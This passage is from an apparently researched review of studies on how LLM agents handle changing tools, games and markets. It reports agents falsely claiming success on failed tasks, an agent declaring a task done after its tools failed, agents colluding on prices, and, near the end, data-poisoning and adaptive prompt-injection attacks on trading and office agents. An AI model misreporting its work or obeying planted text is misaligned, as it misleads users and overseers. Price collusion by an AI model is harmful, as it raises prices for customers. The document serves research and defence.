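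The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements on four of the five facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and an opponent's card. The models' statements were more accurate on the fifth, the secret word in the word game, but that fact required a cruder probe.

A probe can be accurate because it computes the answer itself, even if the model has not. To check this, the researchers trained a similar formula directly on the information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, since that strategy is close to a simple count of past moves. It was near chance for the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the inference for those two.

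Even so, the beliefs were fragile. When the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each played A, the larger models' probes identified the right one more than 75% of the time, but accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance when the model first had to work out each opponent's strategy from its payoffs. In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest. The beliefs also responded less well to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between actual and correct changes in belief had fallen by more than half. An opponent could try to exploit this by making a good first impression and changing its play later.

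The larger mismatch was between the models' beliefs and their actions. In the two-action games, the researchers calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best action for its decoded belief. This was more than the model actually earned in about 95% of games. Llama's own choices covered only 34% of the distance between random play and the best possible play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

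The 95% figure counts even tiny gains, and a model that gives any probability to the worse action will usually earn less than a rule that always picks the better one. This is not the whole explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern when they replaced each model's probabilities with its single most likely action. The result does not depend on the probe either, because acting on the belief the model stated in words would also have earned more.

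One cause was a preference for the letter A. Models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best action, but gave B much less when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter. To test whether the beliefs affected actions, they also shifted the models' internal states in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the choices more, but didn't reliably raise the payoff.

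These are fairly small open models, and in the two-action games they had to answer with a single letter. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, showed little gap between belief and action in two-action games but a larger one in three-action games.

An adaptive opponent could still exploit a model that closed the gap. The opponents in the two-action games played fixed strategies, so always choosing the best reply was correct. In matching pennies, an agent that always acts on its belief is predictable to anyone who can guess that belief. An opponent could show heads until the agent expected it, then show tails.

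### How many hands of poker a ranking needs

A poker player has to mix bluffs with honest bets while looking for patterns in the opponent's play. The game involves so much luck that differences in skill take many hands to show.

In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each at a shared table. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15,730 chips, Grok 4 gained 3,705, and Kimi K2 lost 12,558. The other four, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost between 937 and 2,785 chips, and Singla and colleagues regard them as statistically tied.

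The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how much luck affected the results. Grok's result in a single tournament had a standard deviation of 455 chips, so its total over 50 tournaments has a standard error of about 3,200. Grok finished second, but its gain is only a little more than one standard error, so it could be luck. Claude's gain is about three standard errors and Kimi's loss about four, so those two results are unlikely to be luck.

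The closer two players' average results are, the more hands it takes to tell them apart. If the averages stayed the same, separating Grok from GPT-5.4 by two standard errors would take about 4,000 hands. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.1 finished 123 chips apart, and separating them by the same margin would take more than five million. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat the players' results as independent, even though one player's chips come from the others.

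The study also tested memory by letting models carry notes from one session to the next. This appeared to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi, each by more than 100 chips per session, but neither effect was statistically significant with ten paired sessions per model.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, play two-player poker. Each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The software dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the players' seats and cards the second time. This gave both players the same good and bad hands, which removes much of the luck but not all of it, because different bets lead to different situations.

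This tournament also gave the models a chance to adapt. They played in blocks of 100 hands, with the full history of the block in the prompt, and saw each other's private cards after every hand. Their instructions were to play the equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. The models kept no memory between blocks, so an opponent had at most 100 hands to learn a model's habits.

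Playing many hands of one game makes a ranking reliable for that game only. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models over 50 games and then checked how well smaller selections of games reproduced that ranking. With five games, the typical rank correlation with the full list was 0.89, but in the worst 5% of selections it was 0.68 or lower. With 25 games, these figures rose to 0.97 and 0.87. Counting wins instead of chips also changed the ranking, which then correlated at only 0.77 with the original, because it favoured models that won often but by small amounts.

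Playing more hands also wouldn't make the ranking a measure of exploitability. Each model in *Game Arena* plays nine others, none of which was trained to beat it. A weakness that those nine don't find within 100 hands doesn't affect the ranking, however many 100-hand blocks they play.

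## Software tasks in which tools and rules change

An agent that does office work or programming can take almost any action, whereas a player in a bandit task or a card game chooses from a short list of moves. The agent's plan usually relies on unstated conditions, such as a folder accepting new files or a calendar still using the same name for its list of participants. When one of these conditions changes, the agent has much the same problem as a bandit player whose chosen option has stopped giving rewards, but it has far more possible causes to check.

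To test how agents cope with change, researchers keep the goal fixed, alter something a successful plan relied on, and compare the results with those on the unchanged task.

### Breaking one assumption

The researchers behind *When Successful Strategies Fail* built AGNI, a system that produces such pairs of tasks for agents that work by typing commands in a terminal. GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

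1. It attempts a task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, it lists the assumptions behind the attempts.
2. It proposes a change that would break one of these assumptions and edits the environment to match. The instruction and the grading stay the same.
3. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts.
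4. AGNI discards the task if a successful attempt didn't have to adapt, or if any attempt cheated.

In one pair of tasks, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in log files. In the changed version, the files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing.

The researchers ran seven models five times on each of 345 pairs from three benchmarks. The table gives success rates on the largest set, which has 140 pairs.

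| Model | Unchanged | Changed | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 62% | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 93% | 75% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 74% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 29% | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 72% | 36% | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65% | 24% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the unchanged tasks but clearly worse on the changed ones, so success under familiar conditions does not reliably predict how well a model adapts. On the other two sets, the average success rate fell from 64% to 38% and from 56% to 40%.

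When agents were told exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, they recovered 72% of the lost success on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change while working, not from the changed tasks being harder. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the other models isn't neutral, because GPT-5.5 supplied the plans that AGNI broke and had to be able to solve every changed task. The changes still affected the other models, since agents encountered the changed component in at least 91% of runs.

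### Four ways to fail

After a change, an agent can go wrong in four ways:

- **Not looking.** It never examines anything that would reveal the change.
- **Seeing but not diagnosing.** In the log task, one GPT-5.5 run noticed that its counts of zero were suspicious, repeated similar searches, and reported zero anyway.
- **Diagnosing but not acting.** It knows the cause but continues with the old plan.
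- **Relying on outdated memory.** It trusts a record of what worked before the change.

Outdated memory can also cause the other failures, since an agent that trusts its records has less reason to look.

To find where the terminal agents went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read each run and judge whether the agent had noticed that something was different, diagnosed the cause and revised its plan. Grok-4.20 noticed in 80% of runs, diagnosed the cause in 55% and revised its plan in 47%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81%, 79% and 78%. When Grok noticed a change but didn't revise its plan, it usually hadn't diagnosed the cause.

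These figures depend on the judge, GPT-5.5, which may follow its own style of reasoning more easily than Grok's. An agent can also understand a problem without writing the diagnosis down.

### Choosing what to test

Terminal agents usually run into the change because their old plan stops working. An agent that has to decide what to examine can miss the change more easily. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, tested eight models on this kind of problem. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who ran the planet games.)

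In each of 256 episodes, the agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare. Each case is a set of numbers, and the agent picks one of four responses, ordered from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines which response earns the highest reward. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see the reward for every response. Partway through the episode, the rule changes without warning. It replaces one of the numbers it depends on with another and reverses the effect of a third, so a high value of that third number might now call for a weaker response instead of a stronger one.

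Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and GPT-6 Luna 35 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100. Scores were 6.2 points higher on average when the rule stayed the same. The six models that had clearly beaten chance lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after the rule changed, and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

Requiring the agents to run more tests didn't help. The average number of different test cases rose from 34 to 54, while the score fell by two points. However, the starting average of 34 matches the main results only if Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Sol are excluded, so the finding may not apply to these two models, which are the best.

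Repeating an old test is more informative than running a new one, because a different result for the same case shows directly that the rule has changed. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old test per episode and scored 10% on identifying what had changed, while Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about ten and scored 64%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most, 16 per episode, but scored only 45%. Across episodes of the same model, more repeats also went with better identification. Repeating may not have caused the improvement, since an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to repeat its tests.

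Wang and colleagues also asked each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. The two reports were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall, and in 65.6% of those with GPT-6 Luna.

Identical reports don't show why the agent's account of the rule stayed the same. The agent may not have looked again, or it may have seen odd results and misread them. It may also never have found the number that changed, since the reports included only about 61% of the numbers that mattered. The researchers inferred whether an agent had recognised a change by comparing its two reports, so an agent that suspected a change could get no credit for it.

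In another condition, the software kept the cases the agents had already handled in the prompt, instead of removing them as it normally did. This raised scores by 9.4 points on average. The researchers conclude that agents reason well from evidence but are poor at collecting it. Part of the gain may instead come from better memory, because the agents had seen all those cases before.

### Tools that fail in plain sight

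An agent doesn't have to search for evidence if its tools visibly fail. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents 90 scheduling requests and three groups of five tools for finding a meeting time. All 15 tools take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message.

Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. The run then splits into three copies. B keeps working in the first copy, which serves as a control with the same history. A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. Each copy later splits again in the same way. The table shows the share of requests completed over the 25 turns after the first split, from 16 runs per model.

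| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

An agent that changed groups after every failure would find the working group within two switches. In one DeepSeek run, the agent tried two tools from group A, wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from an unrelated tool and declared the task done. It followed the same pattern for all 25 turns. In a few extra runs with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, a clearer message that the tool was temporarily unavailable barely changed their accuracy.

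Only some of the failures were perseveration. DeepSeek had settled on B before the change in 12 of 16 runs, and when it then failed to use C, it went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main problem was learning which group worked in the first place.

Ye's accuracy score multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group of tools after each change, so an agent can complete every request and still score low. For example, an agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool for every request scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this, and averaged 0.14 despite its high completion rates.

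Ye then told the agents to reuse the last successful tool and change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini improved little. Ye also told the agents not to mix groups, which raises the score by definition. When C was the working group, the share of turns in which DeepSeek never used it fell from 36% to zero, which is better evidence of improvement. DeepSeek could evidently act on the failures once told what they meant.

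### When past success gets in the way

The agents in Ye's test had to give up a habit they had formed during the run, but the test didn't compare them with an agent that had no history. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Experience Rot*, with six models and 12,624 episodes. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the people at a meeting are "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other.

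Each agent gets the same final task. Some agents first complete a similar task on the same version, some complete one on the other version, and some have no earlier task. A service accepts a request in the old form without an error but ignores the unsupported field. An agent that writes "attendees" to the new calendar therefore creates a meeting with no participants.

| Where the agent could learn the current usage | No earlier task | Same version earlier | Other version earlier |
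|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition, in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| The documentation, for a field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The documentation, for a number's meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Nowhere before acting | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Agents with outdated experience did much worse than beginners in every case. When the usage was in neither the definition nor the documentation, though, copying the earlier request was a reasonable first guess, because the agent had no way to know that the service had changed. Its mistake was failing to check the stored result afterwards. The 49% is harder to excuse, since the agent could see the current definition. In one run, the agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway, commenting, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

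At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. Agents without experience did so in every run when they could find the fields nowhere else. In the 350 runs with complete documentation and a typed tool definition, 184 agents used the old form and never checked the result, and 183 of them failed. Another 97 used the old form but checked the result, and 94 of them corrected the mistake.

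Agents that choose to check may also be better in other ways, so Xu and colleagues told all agents to check the stored result before finishing. With complete documentation, success rose from 46% to 91%, though the agents needed 6.5 model calls instead of 4. Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%. The agents could usually diagnose and fix the error once they looked at the result, so their main failure was not looking, because they trusted memory.

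Success on the changed version fell as the agents gained experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Storing the experience in a notes file reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the agents often wrote the old field or value into their notes. Users would have had little warning, since the agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

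### Which designs can separate the failures

No single study separates all four failures. AGNI examines each run to distinguish noticing, diagnosing and acting, but its agents start without any record of earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues can isolate the effect of memory because they keep everything else the same. They also record whether the agent looked, but their records show less about whether an agent that looked had understood the problem. Running AGNI's changed tasks with and without notes from the unchanged version would combine the strengths of both studies.

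*AdaExploreBench* measures how much an agent looks by counting repeated tests, but an agent that didn't look and one that misunderstood can produce identical reports. Ye's design almost rules out a failure to look, because every broken tool reports that it failed. However, when an agent stays with the wrong group, the design can't show whether it failed to diagnose the problem or failed to act.

Causes are hardest to separate when everything changes at once. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models on a grid where the agent sees only nearby cells and must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent's view contains errors, some cells have hidden contents, and hazards spread. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another place every 50 steps, and its abilities drift every 100 steps.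 For instance, its moves may fail more often.

Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini 3 models won 34% to 50% of their games on the smallest grid and 26% to 38% on the largest. Qwen3 won one game in total. All games in the main results had disturbances, so the results don't show how much the disturbances added to the difficulty.

The results provide especially little evidence about drift in the agent's abilities. The four stronger models' winning games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, so many would have ended before the first drift at step 100. Drift could still have contributed to losses in longer games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied some disturbances one at a time, with only five games per setting, but drift was not among them.

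### Training on changed tasks

The AGNI researchers also tested whether training could help. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on either 8,000 ordinary tasks or 4,000 ordinary tasks plus a changed version of each. They also tried another method, ECHO, on the ordinary tasks. They then tested the model on tasks it had not seen.

| Training | Unchanged tasks | Changed tasks |
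|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 7% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 57% | 11% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 69% | 26% |
| Ordinary and changed tasks, GRPO | 60% | 29% |
| The same, with a label for each action | 64% | 38% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap in success rate between unchanged and changed tasks, but the rate on changed tasks stayed at about a fifth of the rate on unchanged ones. Adding changed tasks to the training raised that ratio to about half. The model did best when it also labeled the purpose of each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels helped little, and one lowered success on changed tasks to 25%.

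ECHO, trained without any changed tasks, did nearly as well on them as GRPO trained with them. General improvements in training may therefore provide some of the benefit of training on changed tasks. AGNI also made the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to expect AGNI's kinds of change. On a harder benchmark, also changed by AGNI, the success rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

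### Are the changes too rare or too strange?

Breaking changes may be much less common in real work than in these tests. AGNI keeps a change only if it breaks the original solution, so its gap measures how much worse agents do when such a change occurs, not how often one occurs. If one task in 50 contained a breaking change, a gap of 31 points would lower overall success by only about 0.6 points.

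How often a service changes also determines whether memory is worth having. When the documentation left out the meaning of a number, valid experience raised success by 37 points over having none, and outdated experience lowered it by 40. Relying on experience would therefore raise success on average as long as the service had changed in fewer than nearly half of cases. With complete documentation and a clear tool definition, agents without experience already succeeded every time, so experience could not improve success and became harmful if the service changed.

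Some of the changes are contrived. In one AGNI task, a fake copy of a standard command won't start a server, although the real command still works. An AI judge rated how plausible the changes were, but the researchers used the ratings to select a varied mix, not to exclude unlikely changes. Other changes are familiar to programmers, such as a Windows line ending that stops a script from running, or a forgotten setting that overrides a program's configuration.

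The changes to the services also resemble differences between real interfaces. Xu and colleagues found that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the task manager Todoist and the lowest in others. Day 0 is Monday in one of Python's functions and Sunday in one of JavaScript's. They cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. These examples make silent mistakes plausible, although they show differences between interfaces rather than changes to one interface over time.

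Real changes may also be harder to handle than the injected ones. Xu and colleagues note that real changes often come in groups, and that some produce partial errors. A partial error could alert an agent that would not otherwise have checked for changes, but several changes at once would make it harder to work out which one broke the plan.

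## Markets and deployed agents

In a market, unlike in a laboratory button-pressing task, other people can profit from an agent's mistakes and so have a reason to look for them.

An agent can end up with a bad deal for at least three reasons. It may explore too little, for instance by never trying another price. It may be predictable, so that others can plan around its choices. Or it may believe a false claim in a message. Each problem needs its own remedy, because checking claims doesn't make an agent less predictable, and trying more prices doesn't protect it from forged messages.

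### A shop whose customers asked for discounts

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money.

Customers got deals that were bad for Claudius mostly by asking for them. They talked it into issuing discount codes, which many others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing codes, but it was offering them again within days.

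This is the clearest sign in the shop that Claudius was predictable, because a customer who had seen it grant one discount could expect the next request to work too. Claudius may also have lost track of the decision, since the shop's full history didn't fit into a prompt and it relied on its own notes.

Claudius's pricing looks more like poor exploration. A shopkeeper finds out what customers will pay by trying different prices, which makes pricing a kind of bandit task. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

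Other losses had little to do with exploring prices. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The offer had already revealed the profit, so Claudius had nothing left to find out. Claudius also quoted prices for the metal cubes without looking up their cost, though it could have checked, just as the software agents could have opened the documentation. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many of these cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

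### What the second version changed

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) involved a shop run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. Its prompts included instructions to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

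Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which both meant losing all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

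It is unclear how much the manager contributed to the 80% drop, because the shop had no control group and many things changed at once. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so some of the drop may be due to fewer requests rather than the shopkeeper refusing more of them.

The new procedures helped with ordinary sales but didn't stop Claudius from believing what people told it. When the staff were choosing a name for the manager, Claudius accepted without evidence one employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After another suggestion, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. Experimenting with prices wouldn't have prevented these errors, because they came from misplaced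 trust in text. Both agents also nearly made a mistake without being deceived. They were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, and didn't know that a 1958 US law bans such contracts until an employee told them.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop in their newsroom, where they found ways to get goods for free. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the agent there was quickly manipulated.

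The customers in these deployments were unusual. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines run by agents, all in the offices of AI companies or others close to the field. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Ordinary customers might try less often, or try harder if more money were at stake.

### Shops, a café and a market in 2026

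Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve the customers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna's mistakes include ordering too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

An agent called Mona had similar trouble ordering stock for a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. These mistakes are weak evidence about any of the three weaknesses, because Mona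 didn't take account of what the kitchen could do, and nobody was deceiving it or predicting its moves.

Anecdotes like these can't show how often an agent fails, or whether another agent would have done better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) has a comparison group. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent had a budget of $100, and the employees couldn't intervene once trading began. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

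Anthropic ran that market and three others in parallel. In two of the four, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know which market was real. It was one of the two with only Opus agents, so the comparison between the models is based on deals that nobody carried out, though they were for goods that people really owned.

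People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20. The gap is larger in the raw averages, where Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different items, so some of the gap may come from what the agents bought.

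The results don't show why Haiku did worse. It may have considered too few offers, made predictable concessions, or argued less well. One example hints that it explored too little. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Opening at $40 makes it hard for a seller to find out that a buyer would have paid $65.

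People hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive or hostile, so the experiment doesn't test how the agents would cope with a trader who tried to cheat them.

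### Competing vending machines in a simulation

Simulations can run the same models through the same year of business several times. In *Vending-Bench 2*, also by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year, dealing with some adversarial suppliers. The main score is the average final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Claude Opus 5 later reached $11,182, according to TechFeed.

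These balances show that newer models can run a profitable business for a long time. They don't measure exploration alone, because a good balance also depends on bargaining, bookkeeping and remembering to restock.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 took part in a round in July 2026. They knew that their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but that matches its average from the solo runs.)

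The agents soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 4.6 had also fixed prices in an earlier Arena test. An agent that keeps to an agreed price is easy to undercut because its rivals know what it will charge. If it does so only because a rival promised to do the same, it is trusting a message it could have checked against the rival's actual prices. One round isn't enough to tell how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's $400 lead came from breaking the agreement, or which of the two leading models is better at this game.

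### Pricing against a mixture of rivals

Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied two simulated firms that set prices simultaneously each round and then saw each other's prices. Both earn more if both prices are high, but each has an incentive to undercut the other.

A pricing strategy's profit depends on the rival, so Luo and colleagues scored each strategy against a mixture of rivals. They prepared six versions of GPT-5-mini, varying the record of earlier play and the advice each was given. They then paired the versions for 50 rounds of choosing among four prices. The score below is a version's expected profit when the rival is equally likely to be any of the six. A score of 0 is the profit under ordinary competition, and 100 is each firm's share of a monopoly's profit.

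| Record of earlier play | Advice in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Against tit-for-tat | Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | 37 |
| Against a robust learning program | None | 26 |
| Against a robust learning program | Expect the rival to learn the best response to you | 15 |
| Against a copy of itself | Predict the rival's strategy and respond to it | 15 |
| None | None | 11 |
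| Against a copy of itself | Expect the rival to learn the best response to you | 11 |

An even mixture includes rivals that no sensible firm would choose, so Luo and colleagues also looked for an equilibrium mixture of the six versions. This mixture uses the first version in the table 44% of the time and the second 56%. The other four earn less against it. When the two equilibrium versions competed against themselves or each other, their profits came close to those of full collusion, at the expense of the simulated customers.

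A strategy can score well against a mixture of rivals and still be easy to exploit. Luo and colleagues estimated each version's policy by asking it for a price 16 times in every situation, then calculated the best reply to that policy. The top-scoring version fell roughly into the group that cooperates well but does badly against a best reply, while the second-highest scorer held up. The version given no record of earlier play and no advice could also exploit the top scorer. Warning an agent about a rival that learns lowered its score from 26 to 15 with the same record of earlier play.

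The study also shows agents that stop exploring. Most versions behaved as if one betrayal ended cooperation for good, so they couldn't discover that a rival had become willing to cooperate again. Against some rivals, though, the top scorer still tried the high price after long stretches of competition, and gradually restored cooperation.

The test is far simpler than a real market, with four prices, two firms with equal costs and only six versions of a single model. When the researchers gave two simple learning programs unequal costs, collusion no longer lasted, because the firm with lower costs had more to gain from undercutting. They also tested GPT-5-nano, which mostly chose the competitive price right away, whatever its rival did.

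### Trading agents fed false information

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone plants false information in the sources a multi-agent trading system reads. Analyst agents read news and social media, researcher agents debate, a trader agent proposes a decision and a risk manager agent makes the final decision. In a simulation based on real prices from the first quarter of 2026, the system decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin or one of four large technology stocks.

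The attacker's target is a decision to either buy or sell. The table shows the share of decisions the attacker changed to its target, counting only days when the system would have decided otherwise. The last column shows the average effect of one attempt on the final value of a $100,000 portfolio.

| What the attacker altered | Changed to sell | Changed to buy | Effect per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
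| One news article in ten | 22% | 19% | +$4 |
| One social media post in ten | 30% | 24% | −$30 |
| One of the two debating researchers | 42% | 53% | −$60 |
| The trader's goal | 18% | 14% | +$40 |
| The risk manager's input | 96% | 99% | −$43 |

The attacks in the first two rows exploit misplaced trust in text. Anyone who can publish online could attempt them, while the other three require access to the system itself. None of them depends on learning how the system behaves by watching its decisions. Increasing the share of false news from 10% to 80% of the articles raised the rate of decisions changed to "buy" only from 19% to 31%.

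How often an attack changes a decision is a poor guide to how much money it loses. Attacks on the risk manager almost always worked, yet a typical successful attack left the portfolio's final value unchanged. For example, an order to sell does nothing if the portfolio holds no shares. Changing the trader's goal even raised the portfolio's value on average, because of a few lucky days. Sustained attacks can still be costly. A version of the system that decided by majority vote beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points, but by only 0.3 points when the attacker kept planting false news.

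That version had three analysts that read prices, news and social media and voted on each decision. With GPT-4.1, false news changed only 0.7% of its decisions to "sell" but 44% to "buy". On about 45% of the days that could be changed to "buy", at least one of the other analysts was already voting to buy, so deceiving one analyst was enough for a majority. Misplaced trust is more dangerous when a system is predictable, because an attacker who knows which way it leans can choose the easier direction.

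These systems ran on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, both from 2025. Dividing the work among agents gave some protection. Across three kinds of attack aimed at a "buy" decision, a single GPT-4.1 agent changed its decision 70% of the time, compared with 29% to 48% for the four multi-agent designs.

### Attackers who learn from each refusal

The trading attacks used prepared material, whereas the attacker in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is itself a language model that reads the defender's reply, revises its approach and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender does an office task, such as sorting support tickets or rating vendors, and the attacker controls part of the text the defender reads. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier attempts. Three models each attacked and defended in 21 tasks, for a total of 945 battles.

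| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have missed nearly all of these failures. The table alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned, though. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time.

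Better evidence comes from a control on three tasks, in which all attackers had 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none. So the attackers did adapt, at least on those tasks. Adapting is easier against a defender that forgets earlier rounds, because each attack's chance of success stays fixed while the attacker explores. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

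To compare adaptive attacks with fixed ones, the researchers saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The replayed inputs worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against the other two. An attacker who has found a weakness in a model can therefore usually use it again, but testing a model with attacks developed on another can make it look safer than it is. The 12% is an average of widely varying results. Inputs that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

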